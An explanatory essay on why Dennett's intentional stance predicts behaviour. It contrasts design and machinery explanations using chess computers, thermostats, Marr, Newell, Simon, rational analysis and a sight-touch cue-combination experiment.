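# Why the intentional stance works: good design and actual machinery

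## What is the intentional stance, and what about it needs explaining?

The intentional stance is a method of predicting behaviour by treating a person, an animal or a machine as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want, then expect it to act accordingly. You use this method when you guess that a hungry friend will head for the kitchen. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described and named it in *Intentional Systems* (1971), and in *True Believers* (1981) he asked why it works as well as it does. Philosophers still argue about the answer, partly because it bears on whether a belief is something stored in the head, a pattern in what a creature does, or some of each.

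Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025) defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true, so thinking that there is a mug on the desk counts. The word is used in that sense here, without the suggestion of religion or doubt it often carries in everyday English. A desire is also an attitude towards a way the world might be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that a belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants. Someone who believes that an empty fridge holds milk is mistaken, but someone who only wants milk is not. Beliefs and desires are both "intentional" in a technical sense that is wider than "on purpose". Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987) explains this sense as aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg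 lacks.

An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something and that the system uses because it stands for that thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives a simple example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets steer them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. On Dretske's account, the magnets represent the direction of safe water because their function is to indicate that direction. He did not think the bacteria had beliefs, because he thought beliefs require a network of such systems, built up partly by learning. In a more familiar human case, someone reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for days, then recalls it while watching a video about molluscs. Most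 philosophers of mind, according to the same entry, accept most of the picture this suggests, in which believing something normally involves having a representation of it in the head.

The intentional stance makes no mention of anything in the head, which is a large part of what makes its success puzzling.

### One chess computer, three predictions

Dennett pointed out three ways to predict how a chess computer will respond to your next move.

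In the physical stance, you predict what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. You would trace the energy of your keystroke through the computer's circuits to its reply. That would work in principle, but there would be too many variables to calculate. The physical stance is far more useful when something has broken. It lets you predict that a computer that is unplugged or full of flood water will not reply, which you could not predict from knowledge of chess or programming.

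You could also predict what the machine will do by getting its program and following the instructions yourself. This is the design stance, in which you ignore what the machine is made of and assume it will do what it is designed to do. You can treat the machine as an arrangement of strategy-generators and consequence-testers, or in more detail as multipliers and dividers, or as transistors and switches. At each level you assume that every part works, so your prediction will be wrong if the machine breaks down.

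The third way to predict the computer's move is to work out which move would be most rational, given its goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the rules, and the information it has about the position and perhaps about you, such as your weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. This is the intentional stance. Like the design stance, it relies on the machine working as designed, but it also relies on the design being good. Your prediction can therefore fail because of a flaw in the programming, even if every part works. It can also fail because you are too weak a player to find the best move. Dennett called such predictions very precarious, but they came true often enough to be useful, which he credited to the programmers.

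He also claimed that no other method was manageable for the best chess programs of 1971, since even their designers could no longer predict their moves by following the code. In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, a result that MIT Technology Review's *higher games* looks back on. Someone who plays much worse than such a machine can seldom predict its next move, but can still be fairly sure that it will not give its queen away for nothing.

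An opponent will take the intentional stance toward the computer, a programmer improving it will take the design stance, and someone repairing it will take the physical stance. One person can switch between all three without contradiction. You will also predict the same move whether you speak of the computer's "beliefs" or its "information store".

### Working out what it ought to believe and want

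Dennett broke the method into steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

A mouse can see a cat waiting at a hole on its left and cheese at a hole on its right. You attribute to it beliefs about where the cat and the cheese are, and desires to eat and to avoid the cat, and you predict that it will go right. You don't need to know about maze experiments or this mouse's training, but you do have to assume that the mouse can draw conclusions from its beliefs. If it could believe that there is a cat on the left, and that it had better not go left when there is a cat there, and still go left, you could predict nothing from those beliefs. Dennett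 added that you may describe this ability as a rule of inference the mouse follows or as one more thing it believes. The prediction is the same either way, so you can't tell from its success which description is right.

The stance depends mostly on what "ought" means, which the 1981 paper explains. For beliefs, the rule is to attribute to the system all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. Experience matters because exposure normally brings knowledge. A man who was awake and watching while someone loaded a gun will have trouble persuading anyone that he didn't know it was loaded. Interests matter because people ignore most of what is in front of them. Hardly anyone in a crowded room knows the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, though anyone who cared could count. The rule attributes slightly too many beliefs, since people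 forget even important things.

You start by attributing desires for survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain, procreation and entertainment, which need no further reason. You then add desires for whatever the agent believes is good for it or is the best means to something else it wants.

Each rule depends on the other, and Dennett admitted that this looks circular. When a man stands under a tree, you must assume that he wants to stay dry to infer that he believes it is raining, and you must assume that he believes the tree will shelter him to infer that he wants to stay dry. The "ought" limits which beliefs and desires you can attribute. The creature has needs it must meet to survive, its behaviour has regularities, and you assume that it is designed well enough for its beliefs and desires to suit its circumstances. Without that assumption, almost any behaviour would fit some pair of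 belief and desire.

Speech complicates the attribution of beliefs and desires. A customer can ask for a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, and it is hard to see how anyone could attribute such an exact desire to a creature that could not talk. But Dennett suspected that the words are often more exact than the desire was before the customer spoke. He imagined a diner who orders baked beans and is asked how many, a question that demands more precision than the desire had. He warned that people who think mainly about cases like these can easily come to find it obvious that beliefs and desires are like sentences stored in the head.

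### False beliefs

Under the rule for beliefs, we attribute only true beliefs, but people also have false ones. Dennett answers that a false belief needs a special story about where it came from, and that the story will consist mainly of true beliefs. You might believe something false because Jones told you so, yet be right that he told you, that he is clever and that he meant no deceit. Or you might believe there is a snake on the barstool because you seem to see one, yet be right that you seem to see it and that you are sitting in a bar a yard from the stool. The error itself has to enter somewhere, through an illusion, a lapse of memory or a fraud.

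When we can't think of such a story, we hesitate to attribute the belief at all. A man in a bar once phoned a biologist Dennett knew and asked him to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds. When the biologist said they are not, the man swore and hung up. He may really have believed that rabbits were birds, but most people would want to hear more before accepting that. Strange or self-destructive desires need explaining in the same way.

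It follows that believers mostly believe truths. Dennett guessed that less than a tenth of a person's beliefs would fall outside the basic rule, though he doubted that anyone could find an agreed way to count them. He argued that even someone whose whole picture of the world is mistaken has mostly true beliefs. His example was the Greek philosopher Democritus, whose physics he supposed, for the sake of argument, to be entirely false. Democritus still had countless everyday beliefs, such as which house he lived in and what makes a good pair of sandals, and his physics hardly affected them. The argument is persuasive if these everyday beliefs count. Dennett allowed that people who find the conclusion incredible may be using "belief" for something narrower, such as the considered opinions a person would put into words.

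### What the stance predicts well and badly

In a typical chess position, a player has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering. With the intentional stance, we often can't predict which of those few the player will choose, but we can rule out the rest. Similarly, we can't use it to predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, or the words a politician will use in a speech, but we may be able to predict with some confidence that the trader will leave utility shares alone today, or that the politician will break with the party and back the unions.

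Dennett regarded this vagueness about detail as a strength, because it allows one prediction to build on another. Suppose the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like this has happened, but we can easily predict what would follow. The President would confer with the Cabinet and relieve him of his duties, journalists would report it, editorials would follow, and readers would write letters about the editorials. We can predict this without knowing who would telephone whom or what they would say, and no usable extension of physics or biology would let us do the same. Dennett gave illustrations rather than success rates, but it would be hard to deny that people make such predictions all the time and are mostly right.

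### Who counts as a believer

An intentional system, as Dennett uses the term, is anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively. His 1971 definition said only that one can explain and predict such a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it, not that it really has them. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, stresses that on this definition the stance's success is a pragmatic matter, separate from whether the object really has beliefs. By 1981 Dennett had dropped this reservation and held that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer, and that to believe some particular thing is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. His later summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), extends the term "intentional system" to anything that is predictable in this way, "whatever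 its innards".

One worry is that anything could count as having beliefs and desires if the test is whether the intentional stance predicts its behaviour. Dennett raised this himself, using the lectern he was speaking from. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does, so the stance predicts its behaviour perfectly.

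The prediction that the lectern will do nothing is also worthless, because everybody knew it beforehand and Dennett picked the belief and desire to fit, without deriving them from any rule about needs or experience. For people, animals and chess computers, the stance gives predictions that nobody had in advance and often could not get by any other practical method. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a further test, the unity condition. An animal gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and a purely physiological account is unlikely to find anything common to all those episodes and only those. "It wants food" picks out what they have in common. The lectern fails this test too, because it only ever does one thing.

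A critic can reply that both tests measure our own ignorance, because a physicist who knew everything could predict the chess computer and the trader without mentioning beliefs. Dennett conceded that adopting the stance is optional, but insisted that how well it would work if someone adopted it is an objective fact about the system. This is enough to rule out the lectern as a believer, but whether it is enough to make beliefs real is a much harder question.

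Intuition doesn't settle which things have beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on Dennett's view a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine has them, which strikes many people as too generous. It also imagines Rudolfo, an alien who arrives by spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. Nobody knows what is inside him, yet it seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. Perhaps the two cases seem different because Rudolfo copes with a whole society, while the machine only plays chess. Dennett himself called the machine's rationality "pinched and artificial".

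### How a strategy works and why it works

Astrologers put a person's date and hour of birth into a formula and read off predictions. This doesn't work, but Dennett asked his readers to imagine that it did for some people. We would want to know how the astrologers made their predictions, which we could learn by questioning them, reading their books and watching them work. We would also want to know why their method worked, but they might not be able to tell us. They could predict accurately even if they had a silly theory of why it worked, or no theory at all.

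The intentional stance's rules for attributing beliefs and desires describe how to make predictions, but they do not explain why starting from what an agent ought to think and do should help predict what a body actually does. Dennett was confident that if you asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. We can predict this without knowing anything about brains, and the prediction would hold equally well for Martians if we could talk to them. He argued that its success therefore cannot confirm or refute any particular account of how mathematicians work inside. By 1981 he thought the question of why the stance works had two very different answers, one about good design and one about machinery.

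## What are the two explanations of its success?

In the last part of *True Believers*, Dennett gave both explanations for a thermostat and then for a person. A thermostat is about the simplest thing anyone could treat as an intentional system. You can say that it believes the room is too cold, wants it warmer and thinks that turning on the boiler will help. From this you can correctly predict that it will turn on the boiler.

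According to the design explanation, the intentional stance works on a thermostat because the thermostat is well designed. Engineers built it to keep a room at the temperature on the dial, so it does what something with that goal ought to do. Dennett added that they also built it to be easy to understand and operate from the intentional stance. The machinery explanation describes what happens inside the thermostat when the room cools, and how that starts the boiler. Anyone can find this out by taking the thermostat apart and studying it.

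The design explanation for people is that evolution has designed them to be rational, so they mostly believe and want what they ought to. The machinery explanation would describe how the brain produces the behaviour we predict. In 1981, Dennett thought nobody could give a good one.

The word "design" can mislead, because a machinery explanation also describes a design, while the design explanation appeals only to the fact that the design is good. In Dennett's example, almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the outside, without knowing whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight, or has brass wheels or silicon chips inside. As you describe the clock's design in more detail, perhaps down to the gears, you move from trusting that it works towards explaining how it works.

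The design explanations for thermostats and people are not quite parallel either. The thermostat's designers wanted it to do something and believed that a certain arrangement of parts would do it, whereas natural selection, which shaped people, has no wants or beliefs. Borgo, Garbacz and Vermaas (2010) found two ways to interpret Dennett's design stance, only one of which requires taking the intentional stance toward a designer. If "well designed" had to mean "arranged as a competent designer intended", the design explanation for the thermostat would rest on the beliefs and desires of engineers, so it would use the intentional stance to explain the intentional stance's own success. There would be no design explanation for people unless someone had designed them. Dennett needs a sense of "designed" that also covers hearts and kidneys, which he listed among the things whose behaviour we can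 predict from the design stance.

### True but uninformative

Dennett credited the design explanation for people, that evolution made them rational, with "the virtues of truth and brevity", but called it "strikingly uninformative". You learn little from it about how the brain works, just as you would learn little about brakes if you asked a mechanic why pressing the pedal stops your car and heard that the car is well designed. That answer would be equally true of a kettle, or of a car with entirely different brakes, and you could not use it to build or mend a brake.

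If the design explanation is true, the stance's successes are not luck, as any successes of astrology would be. We should also expect the stance to fail when a thermostat is broken, or when a creature is far from the surroundings that shaped it. But for people, the explanation depends on the claim that evolution made us rational. Dennett wrote that our long evolutionary history "guarantees" that the stance is a safe bet, which is a strong word, since natural selection favours survival and reproduction rather than rationality as such.

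Dennett mentioned a behaviourist explanation of why the stance works with people, associated with the psychologist B. F. Skinner. On that view, to say that a man wants ice cream is to say that eating it has rewarded him in the past, which left him inclined to do things that get him more. We rarely know the details of that history, but we can make shrewd guesses, and talk about his desires is shorthand for those guesses. Dennett replied that even if all this were true, it would tell us very little about how the machinery inside the man regulates those inclinations. Skinner's account is closer to a design explanation, with a lifetime of rewards in the role that evolution has in Dennett's.

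A more popular account in 1981 was the language of thought, the hypothesis that thoughts are internal structures built from reusable parts, the way sentences are built from words. If it is right, the rules we use to predict people also roughly describe their internal machinery. Dennett expected some loose version of it to prove correct, mainly because nobody had imagined a plausible alternative in any detail. But he objected to the claim that it had to be.

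### Two claims about patterns

Dennett thought that people who thought the language of thought hypothesis was obviously true were confusing two empirical claims. The first is that the intentional stance describes a real pattern in behaviour. The second is that a roughly matching pattern in the brain produces the behavioural one.

A woman who believes there is milk in the fridge will go there when she wants milk, walk past the shop without stopping, offer a visitor white coffee, and be surprised if the carton is empty. These actions have little in common as bodily movements, but they form a pattern that the belief about milk sums up. Dennett considered the existence of such patterns "confirmed beyond skepticism", and confirming it did not require examining anyone's brain.

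The claim about the brain goes further. It requires a distinct internal state for every, or nearly every, belief or desire we attribute. These states must also affect one another in ways that mirror the reasoning we attribute. Suppose the woman believes that the milk is in the fridge, believes that everything in the fridge is a month old, and concludes that the milk is off. The states for her first two beliefs should together cause the state for her conclusion. These states must also cause her actions. Dennett thought there were reasons to believe all this, but not overwhelming ones.

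You can doubt the claim about the brain without doubting the claim about behaviour, because the evidence for the behavioural pattern is that predictions come true, whatever is inside. If neuroscientists discovered that nothing in the woman's brain corresponded to her belief about the milk, they would refute one theory of why she goes to the fridge, but she would still go. *Instrumentalism 2*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, illustrates this with three versions of an intentional system. Mary is a person, Ruth copies Mary's design, and Sally produces the same behaviour with a different design. The stance works equally well on all three, so its success with Sally doesn't show that she is built like Mary.

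Dennett described a tempting line of thought that helps to explain the confusion. Either you believe there is milk in the fridge or you don't. If you do, that is an objective fact about you, so it must consist in your brain being in a particular physical state. A scientist who knew enough about the brain could then check whether you believed it, even if you refused to answer.

Two people who would act differently in the same circumstances presumably differ somewhere in the brain, but this doesn't show that either of them has a separate state that is the belief about the milk. The difference might be spread across much of the brain and mixed up with everything else they believe. Similarly, a fit runner's body differs from an unfit runner's, but fitness isn't a separate part of the body.

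### Two thermostats

The two claims are easier to distinguish in a case where we know all the machinery. One such case is a pair of thermostats in identical rooms, both set to 20 degrees.

One contains a bimetal strip, two thin layers of different metals bonded together. As the air cools, one metal shrinks more than the other, so the strip bends. When it has bent far enough, it touches an electrical contact, which completes a circuit and starts the boiler. Turning the dial moves the contact, so the strip reaches it at a different temperature.

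The other thermostat contains a chip. Once a minute, a sensor measures the temperature, and the chip stores the result as a number, say 17. It stores the set point, 20, separately. It then compares the two numbers and turns on the boiler if the reading is lower.

From the intentional stance, you would predict that both thermostats will start the boiler, because each believes the room is colder than it wants the room to be. The design explanation is also the same, since engineers designed each one to keep a room at a chosen temperature, and they succeeded. But the machinery explanations have almost nothing in common, since one is about how metals shrink and the other is about comparing stored numbers.

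The chip contains a fairly good match for what we attribute to it. One number corresponds to its belief about the temperature, the other to its desire, and the comparison to working out what to do. If you open a window on a freezing day just after the chip has stored a reading of 20, it will leave the boiler off for up to a minute while the room gets cold. You could say it still believes the room is warm enough, and point to the number that makes this true. The bimetal strip stores no reading that could go out of date, though it takes a moment to cool.

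This contrast isn't perfect. The bend in the strip varies with the temperature, and the position of the contact varies with the set point, so someone determined to find a match could call them the belief and the desire. Dennett was willing to say that even a simple thermostat represents the world in a very undemanding sense. But in the strip, a single movement measures the temperature, compares it with the set point and flips the switch. In the chip these are separate steps, and another program could use the stored reading for something else. So how closely an inner pattern matches our descriptions depends on how many of our distinctions between beliefs, desires and reasoning also exist inside the system.

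Neither thermostat does well on Bennett's unity condition, because a single mechanism explains everything each one does. The two mechanisms are different, but a tenant who has never opened either thermostat could operate both, and would need the machinery explanation only when one of them failed. Dust on the contact could stop the bimetal strip from completing the circuit, while a memory fault could leave the chip with a reading of 200, so that the heating stays off in a freezing flat.

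### Four combinations

A system can have the behavioural pattern, a matching inner pattern, both or neither.

| Behavioural pattern | Matching inner pattern | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The chip thermostat, which stores a reading and a set point and compares them |
| Yes | No | The bimetal thermostat, which controls the temperature without storing a reading |
| No | Yes | The chip thermostat after someone cuts the wire to the boiler: it still stores and compares numbers, but the boiler never responds |
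| No | No | Dennett's lectern, which just stands there |

The chip with the cut wire is awkward for Dennett. If having beliefs is just being reliably predictable from the intentional stance, then the chip lost any beliefs it had when someone cut the wire, although nothing in the chip changed. Dennett could reply that what matters is how the thermostat would behave if someone repaired it. That seems reasonable, since most of us would say that a completely paralysed person still believes things. But this reply changes the test from what a system does to what it would do if part of it were different.

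The table also doesn't show whether the inner pattern produces the behaviour. Suppose a manufacturer adds a digital display to the bimetal thermostat. A new chip stores the temperature and the set point and compares them, but it controls only the display, while the strip still controls the boiler. Both patterns exist and match, but the inner one has no effect on the room. Similarly, finding a brain state that reliably varied with what someone believed would not establish Dennett's claim about the brain. Scientists would also have to change that state and see whether the person's behaviour changed with it.

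### Related distinctions

The biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished proximate causes, which are immediate factors such as physiology, from ultimate causes, which are evolutionary. He asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were the shortening days, to which the bird had responded, and a mass of cold air that had arrived that day. The ultimate causes were that an insect-eating bird would starve there in winter and that the warbler had inherited a tendency to respond to such signals. A screech owl nesting nearby lacked that tendency and stayed. According to *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, Mayr argued that the two kinds of cause are answers to different questions and not alternatives, a view that remains widely accepted.

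The design and machinery explanations are also compatible with each other. They match Mayr's causes well for an instinct like migration, but less well in other cases. Thermostats did not evolve, so their design has no ultimate cause in Mayr's sense. People's beliefs suit their circumstances partly because people learn. Learning is one way a system comes to do what it ought, but it is not an ultimate cause either. The cold air was a proximate cause of the warbler's departure but was not part of the machinery inside the bird.

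David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels of analysis for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system works out and why that suits its task. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, notes that other writers make much the same distinctions under different names, such as content, form and medium. He considers the scheme promising but misleading.

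At Marr's computational level, the two thermostats are the same, because both turn on the boiler when the room is colder than the set point. A description at this level covers what a good thermostat should do and why that would be useful. The design explanation also covers why the one on your wall actually does it, which is that engineers designed it to.

The machinery explanation covers both of Marr's lower levels. For the chip, you can describe the steps of the program and then the circuits that carry them out, but the bimetal strip has hardly any steps to describe. Applying Marr's scheme to a creature also means assuming that the creature contains representations, though not that they match its beliefs one by one.

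Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed the distinction closest to Dennett's. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) argued that we can describe computers at a level above their programs. At this knowledge level, you consider only the system's knowledge, goals and possible actions. You predict its behaviour by assuming that if it knows an action will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. The level below, the symbol level, contains the data structures and the processes that use them.

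Newell argued that no physical structure could simply be the knowledge. A chess player looking at a position may know whether her queen can take a pawn, whether it could do so next move, whether it still could if the bishop moved, and so on. An observer can't set a limit in advance on how many such facts might affect her play. A brain or a computer is finite, so it can't store all of them separately and has to work many out when needed. This is also a problem for a strict version of Dennett's claim about the brain, because we can attribute more beliefs than there are internal states to match them. The claim is more plausible if the internal states match only a core of those beliefs and the machinery derives the rest.

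Newell also stressed how much the knowledge level leaves undecided. In a short story by Frank Stockton, a man must open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a woman he will marry. The princess who loves him finds out which is which and nods towards one. We could know everything she knows and still be unable to say which door she chooses, because her goals conflict and she may have no higher goal that settles the conflict. To predict her choice, we would have to know about the processes that lead to it.

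The knowledge level is a more exact version of the intentional stance, not the design explanation, so its success needs explaining too. The symbol level corresponds to the machinery explanation, but only for systems that use symbols, which excludes the bimetal strip. Newell came closer to a design explanation when he borrowed his colleague Herbert Simon's idea that as an organism adapts, its behaviour comes to depend only on the task it faces, which hides its internal structure from an observer.

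Newell thought he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems, but complained that Dennett treated the levels as dependent on the observer, whereas Newell took them to be real. Newell was discussing Dennett's earlier work. In *True Believers*, Dennett came closer to Newell's view by insisting that the success of the stance is an objective fact.

Dennett drew his own division in *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* (1981). Folk psychology is our everyday way of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. Intentional system theory is a more abstract account of rational agents, which treats them as black boxes. Sub-personal cognitive psychology studies the machinery inside, and is "sub-personal" because it concerns parts of a person, such as processes in the brain, rather than the whole person. Hornsby's *Personal and sub-personal* (2000) defends Dennett's earlier version of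 this contrast. According to Hoffman's *A Reading of Daniel C. Dennet's Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* (2003), Dennett wanted to connect everyday talk about beliefs to physiology in two stages, with intentional system theory in the middle.

Sub-personal cognitive psychology would supply the machinery explanation for people. For the design explanation, Dennett had to appeal to evolution to explain why real people come close to behaving as a rational agent would. Intentional system theory would not supply this explanation, because its account of how a rational agent would behave could be correct even if no such agent existed.

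## How does good design make behaviour predictable?

Dennett advised people who live where spring storms come late to plant apple trees that are cautious about concluding that it is spring. The advice is sound, although apple trees don't conclude anything. A tree that blossoms before the last storm loses its blossom and sets no fruit, so after many generations most wild trees there will descend from trees that blossomed after the storms. Anyone who knows the local weather can predict roughly when these trees will blossom without knowing how they detect spring.

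The design explanation applies the same reasoning to people, animals and machines. It has four premises:

1. Shaping: natural selection, learning or an engineer has favoured systems that do what their situation calls for.
2. Familiar conditions: the system is in working order, and its situation resembles those that shaped it.
3. A narrow answer: the situation calls for one response, or a few similar ones.
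4. Access: the person making the prediction can work out that response from the system's goals and surroundings.

If all four are true, you can predict what the system will do without opening it. But any of them can be false while the others are true. An apple tree from a mild valley will blossom too early in a stormy one, because it is adapted to different conditions. If a father is trying to lose at chess to cheer up his daughter, a spectator who doesn't know this will predict his moves badly, even if they serve his goal well.

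Good design makes behaviour predictable in detail only when the good solutions to a problem are similar. Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, illustrate this with the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of places. Many routes are almost as short as the best one but visit the places in a very different order. If an experienced driver has thirty parcels to deliver, you can predict that she won't drive much further than she has to, but not which street she will visit first. Selection and learning usually produce good solutions rather than perfect ones, so a well-designed system may behave very differently from the best possible one. Chater and Oaksford add that this difficulty doesn't seem to arise in practice for many aspects of thinking.

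The intentional stance's success with something doesn't prove that the thing is well designed, because the stance also works a little on things nobody designed. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths, so you could protect a water pump by making a better path more obvious. The advice is usable, but no process of selection or learning shaped lightning to reach the ground. We therefore need separate evidence that a thing's behaviour was shaped before we can credit good design for the stance's success. We have such evidence for people, other animals and chess computers.

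### Simon's inner and outer environments

Herbert Simon, whose idea about adaptation Newell borrowed, explained why we can often ignore a system's insides. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996, first published in 1969), he distinguishes a system's inner environment (what it is made of and how it is organised) from its outer environment (its surroundings). A clock's inner environment might be springs and gears, and its outer environment a mantelpiece or the cabin of a pitching ship.

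Many Arctic animals have white fur. Simon pointed out that you could predict this by looking at the snow, if you also knew that the animals are often hostile to one another, rely on sight, and somehow adapt to where they live. You would need to know very little else about their biology. Similarly, economists often predict how a firm will change its prices after a new sales tax by assuming only that it maximises profit, without asking who sets the prices or how. It also follows that very different internal machinery can do the same job, as in birds and aeroplanes, or dolphins and tuna.

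According to Simon, if the inner system is properly designed, its behaviour "takes on the shape of the task environment." His best-known example, in the chapter *The Psychology of Thinking*, is an ant walking home across a beach, turning to climb a slope at an angle or to get round a pebble. Someone who saw its path drawn on paper might take it for the track of a skier or of a boat sailing upwind between islands. The path is complicated because the beach is complicated, and another small creature heading for the same spot might take a very similar one. The ant's cells are complicated too, but that may make hardly any difference to its route.

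Simon proposed that the same is true of human thinking, but he counted most of what a person remembers as part of the outer environment. This is a large concession, since people differ greatly in what they remember. It barely weakens the design explanation, though, because anyone using the intentional stance already considers what a person has had the chance to learn.

The inner environment "shows through", in Simon's phrase, when the system can't do everything the task requires. A bridge in normal use is a fairly smooth, level surface, and we learn about its materials only when someone overloads it. An electric motor's behaviour shows its internal limits if we try to make it reverse faster than it can. We learn nothing about how mathematicians' minds work when they multiply seven by five, but if they had to multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, we might learn a good deal from their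 pauses and mistakes.

*Models of Environment* (2016) argues that a system's inner architecture still matters in Simon's work, because it limits how well the system can adapt and because it stays the same when the environment changes. For example, a person who can hold only a few items in mind at once will have trouble with long sums, long sentences and complicated directions.

### Working out what a system ought to do

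"It does what it ought to do" predicts nothing until somebody works out what the system ought to do. The psychologist John Anderson proposed a method for this, called rational analysis, in *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991). He aimed to derive predictions from the statistics of the environment instead of from assumptions about the structure of the mind. The method has six steps:

1. Specify the system's goals precisely.
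2. Build a formal model of the environment to which it is adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about the limits on its computing power.
4. Work out the best behaviour, given the first three steps.
5. Compare this with the evidence.
6. Revise the theory and repeat.

Anderson applied the method to memory. Forgetting might suit the world we live in, though psychologists usually treat it as a fault in how we store or retrieve information. If you read a fact about Iraq one sentence ago, you will probably need it for the next sentence, but you probably won't if you last read about Iraq several days ago. A good memory would therefore make recent items easier to retrieve.

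Anderson assumed that we search memories one at a time and that each takes the same effort to check. If the chance of needing the next memory is *p*, the gain from retrieving it is *G* and the effort of checking it is *C*, the search should stop when *pG* is less than *C*. For example, if a useful memory is worth twenty times the effort of checking it, the search should stop when the chance of needing the next one falls below one in twenty.

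In Anderson's model, this chance falls with time according to a power function, *p* = *At*<sup>−*k*</sup>, where *t* is the time since you last used the memory and *A* and *k* are constants. If *k* were 0.5, a memory would be half as likely to be needed after four days as after one, but the chance wouldn't halve again until day sixteen. So we should forget quickly at first and then more slowly.

Biologists had already used this kind of reasoning in optimal foraging theory to predict how animals search for food. Suppose a wading bird eats large worms, which provide 8 units of energy and take 4 seconds to eat, and small worms, which provide 2 units and take 2 seconds. If it finds a large worm after every 2 seconds of searching, it can gain 8 units every 6 seconds, or about 1.3 units a second, by eating only large worms. It would gain only 1 unit a second while eating a small worm, so it should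 leave the small ones alone. If large worms take 12 seconds to find, a bird that eats nothing else gains only 0.5 units a second, so it should eat the small ones too. Most people would not guess that the number of small worms makes no difference to whether they are worth eating.

Perception researchers use a similar method. They work out how well an ideal observer could do a task with the information available, then compare this with how well people do it. Chater and Oaksford trace the method to research on how little light people can detect, and mention later applications to reading and to recognising letters and objects.

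They also describe such explanations as more systematic versions of our everyday explanations in terms of beliefs and goals. This is true of a theory about what a shopper will buy, but less obviously true of memory, since nobody consciously calculates whether a fact about Iraq is worth looking for. So a successful analysis of memory supports the general argument that good design makes things predictable, but only indirectly supports applying that argument to a whole person's beliefs and desires.

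### Combining sight and touch

One of the clearest tests of the argument is how people combine sight and touch. Suppose you look at a bar while holding it between your finger and thumb. It looks 50 mm high but feels 55 mm high. If you estimated the height many times, the standard deviation of your estimates (a measure of how widely they scatter) would be 1 mm from sight and 2 mm from touch. What height should you settle on?

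You should rely more on sight, because it is more precise, but you should not ignore touch. The best weight for each sense is proportional to one divided by its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The variances are 1 and 4, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.25. Scaled to add up to one, they are 0.8 and 0.2. Your best estimate is then:

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 55 = 51 mm

If the errors in the two senses are independent, the variance of the combined estimate is 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8. This is lower than the variance of either sense alone, and no other weights would make it lower.

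| Weight on sight | Weight on touch | Estimate (mm) | Variance (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 51 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 52.5 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 55 | 4 |

A simple average would be worse than ignoring touch. The calculation also assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that you had no reason beforehand to expect one height more than another. Another advantage of having two sources of information is that one can stand in when the other is missing (Ernst, 2006).

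Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people combine the senses like this by asking four people to judge the height of a virtual bar. The participants saw the bar in a mirror as a three-dimensional pattern of dots. They could not see their right hand, but two robotic devices pushed back against its finger and thumb as a real bar would. The experimenters could therefore make the bar look one height and feel another. They could also make sight less reliable by shifting the dots randomly in depth, at four levels of noise.

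The experimenters first tested each sense alone. Participants saw or felt two bars, one of them always 55 mm high, for one second each and chose the taller. The experimenters recorded how large a difference in height people needed to choose correctly 84% of the time. With touch alone, it was about 8.5% of the 55 mm bar's height, or 4.7 mm. With sight alone, it rose from 4% (2.2 mm) when the dots were clear to 20% (11 mm) with the most noise.

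These results were enough to predict how people would combine the two senses. From the rounded figures, the best weight for sight would be about 0.82 with clear dots and 0.15 with the noisiest ones. To measure the weights people actually used, the experimenters made one bar look up to 6 mm taller or shorter than it felt, then found the height of an ordinary bar that seemed equal to it. For instance, if a bar that looked 58 mm high and felt 52 mm high seemed as tall as an ordinary 57 mm bar, the weight on sight would be (57 − 52) ÷ (58 − 52), or about 0.83.

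As the noise increased, people relied less on sight and more on touch, by roughly the predicted amounts. They were also about as precise as predicted when they used both senses. The same rounded figures imply that the difference they needed should fall to about 2.0 mm with clear dots and 4.3 mm with the noisiest. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, and none of them noticed that a bar's size sometimes looked different from how it felt. The noise changed at random from trial to trial, so they must have adjusted the weights during the one second that each bar appeared.

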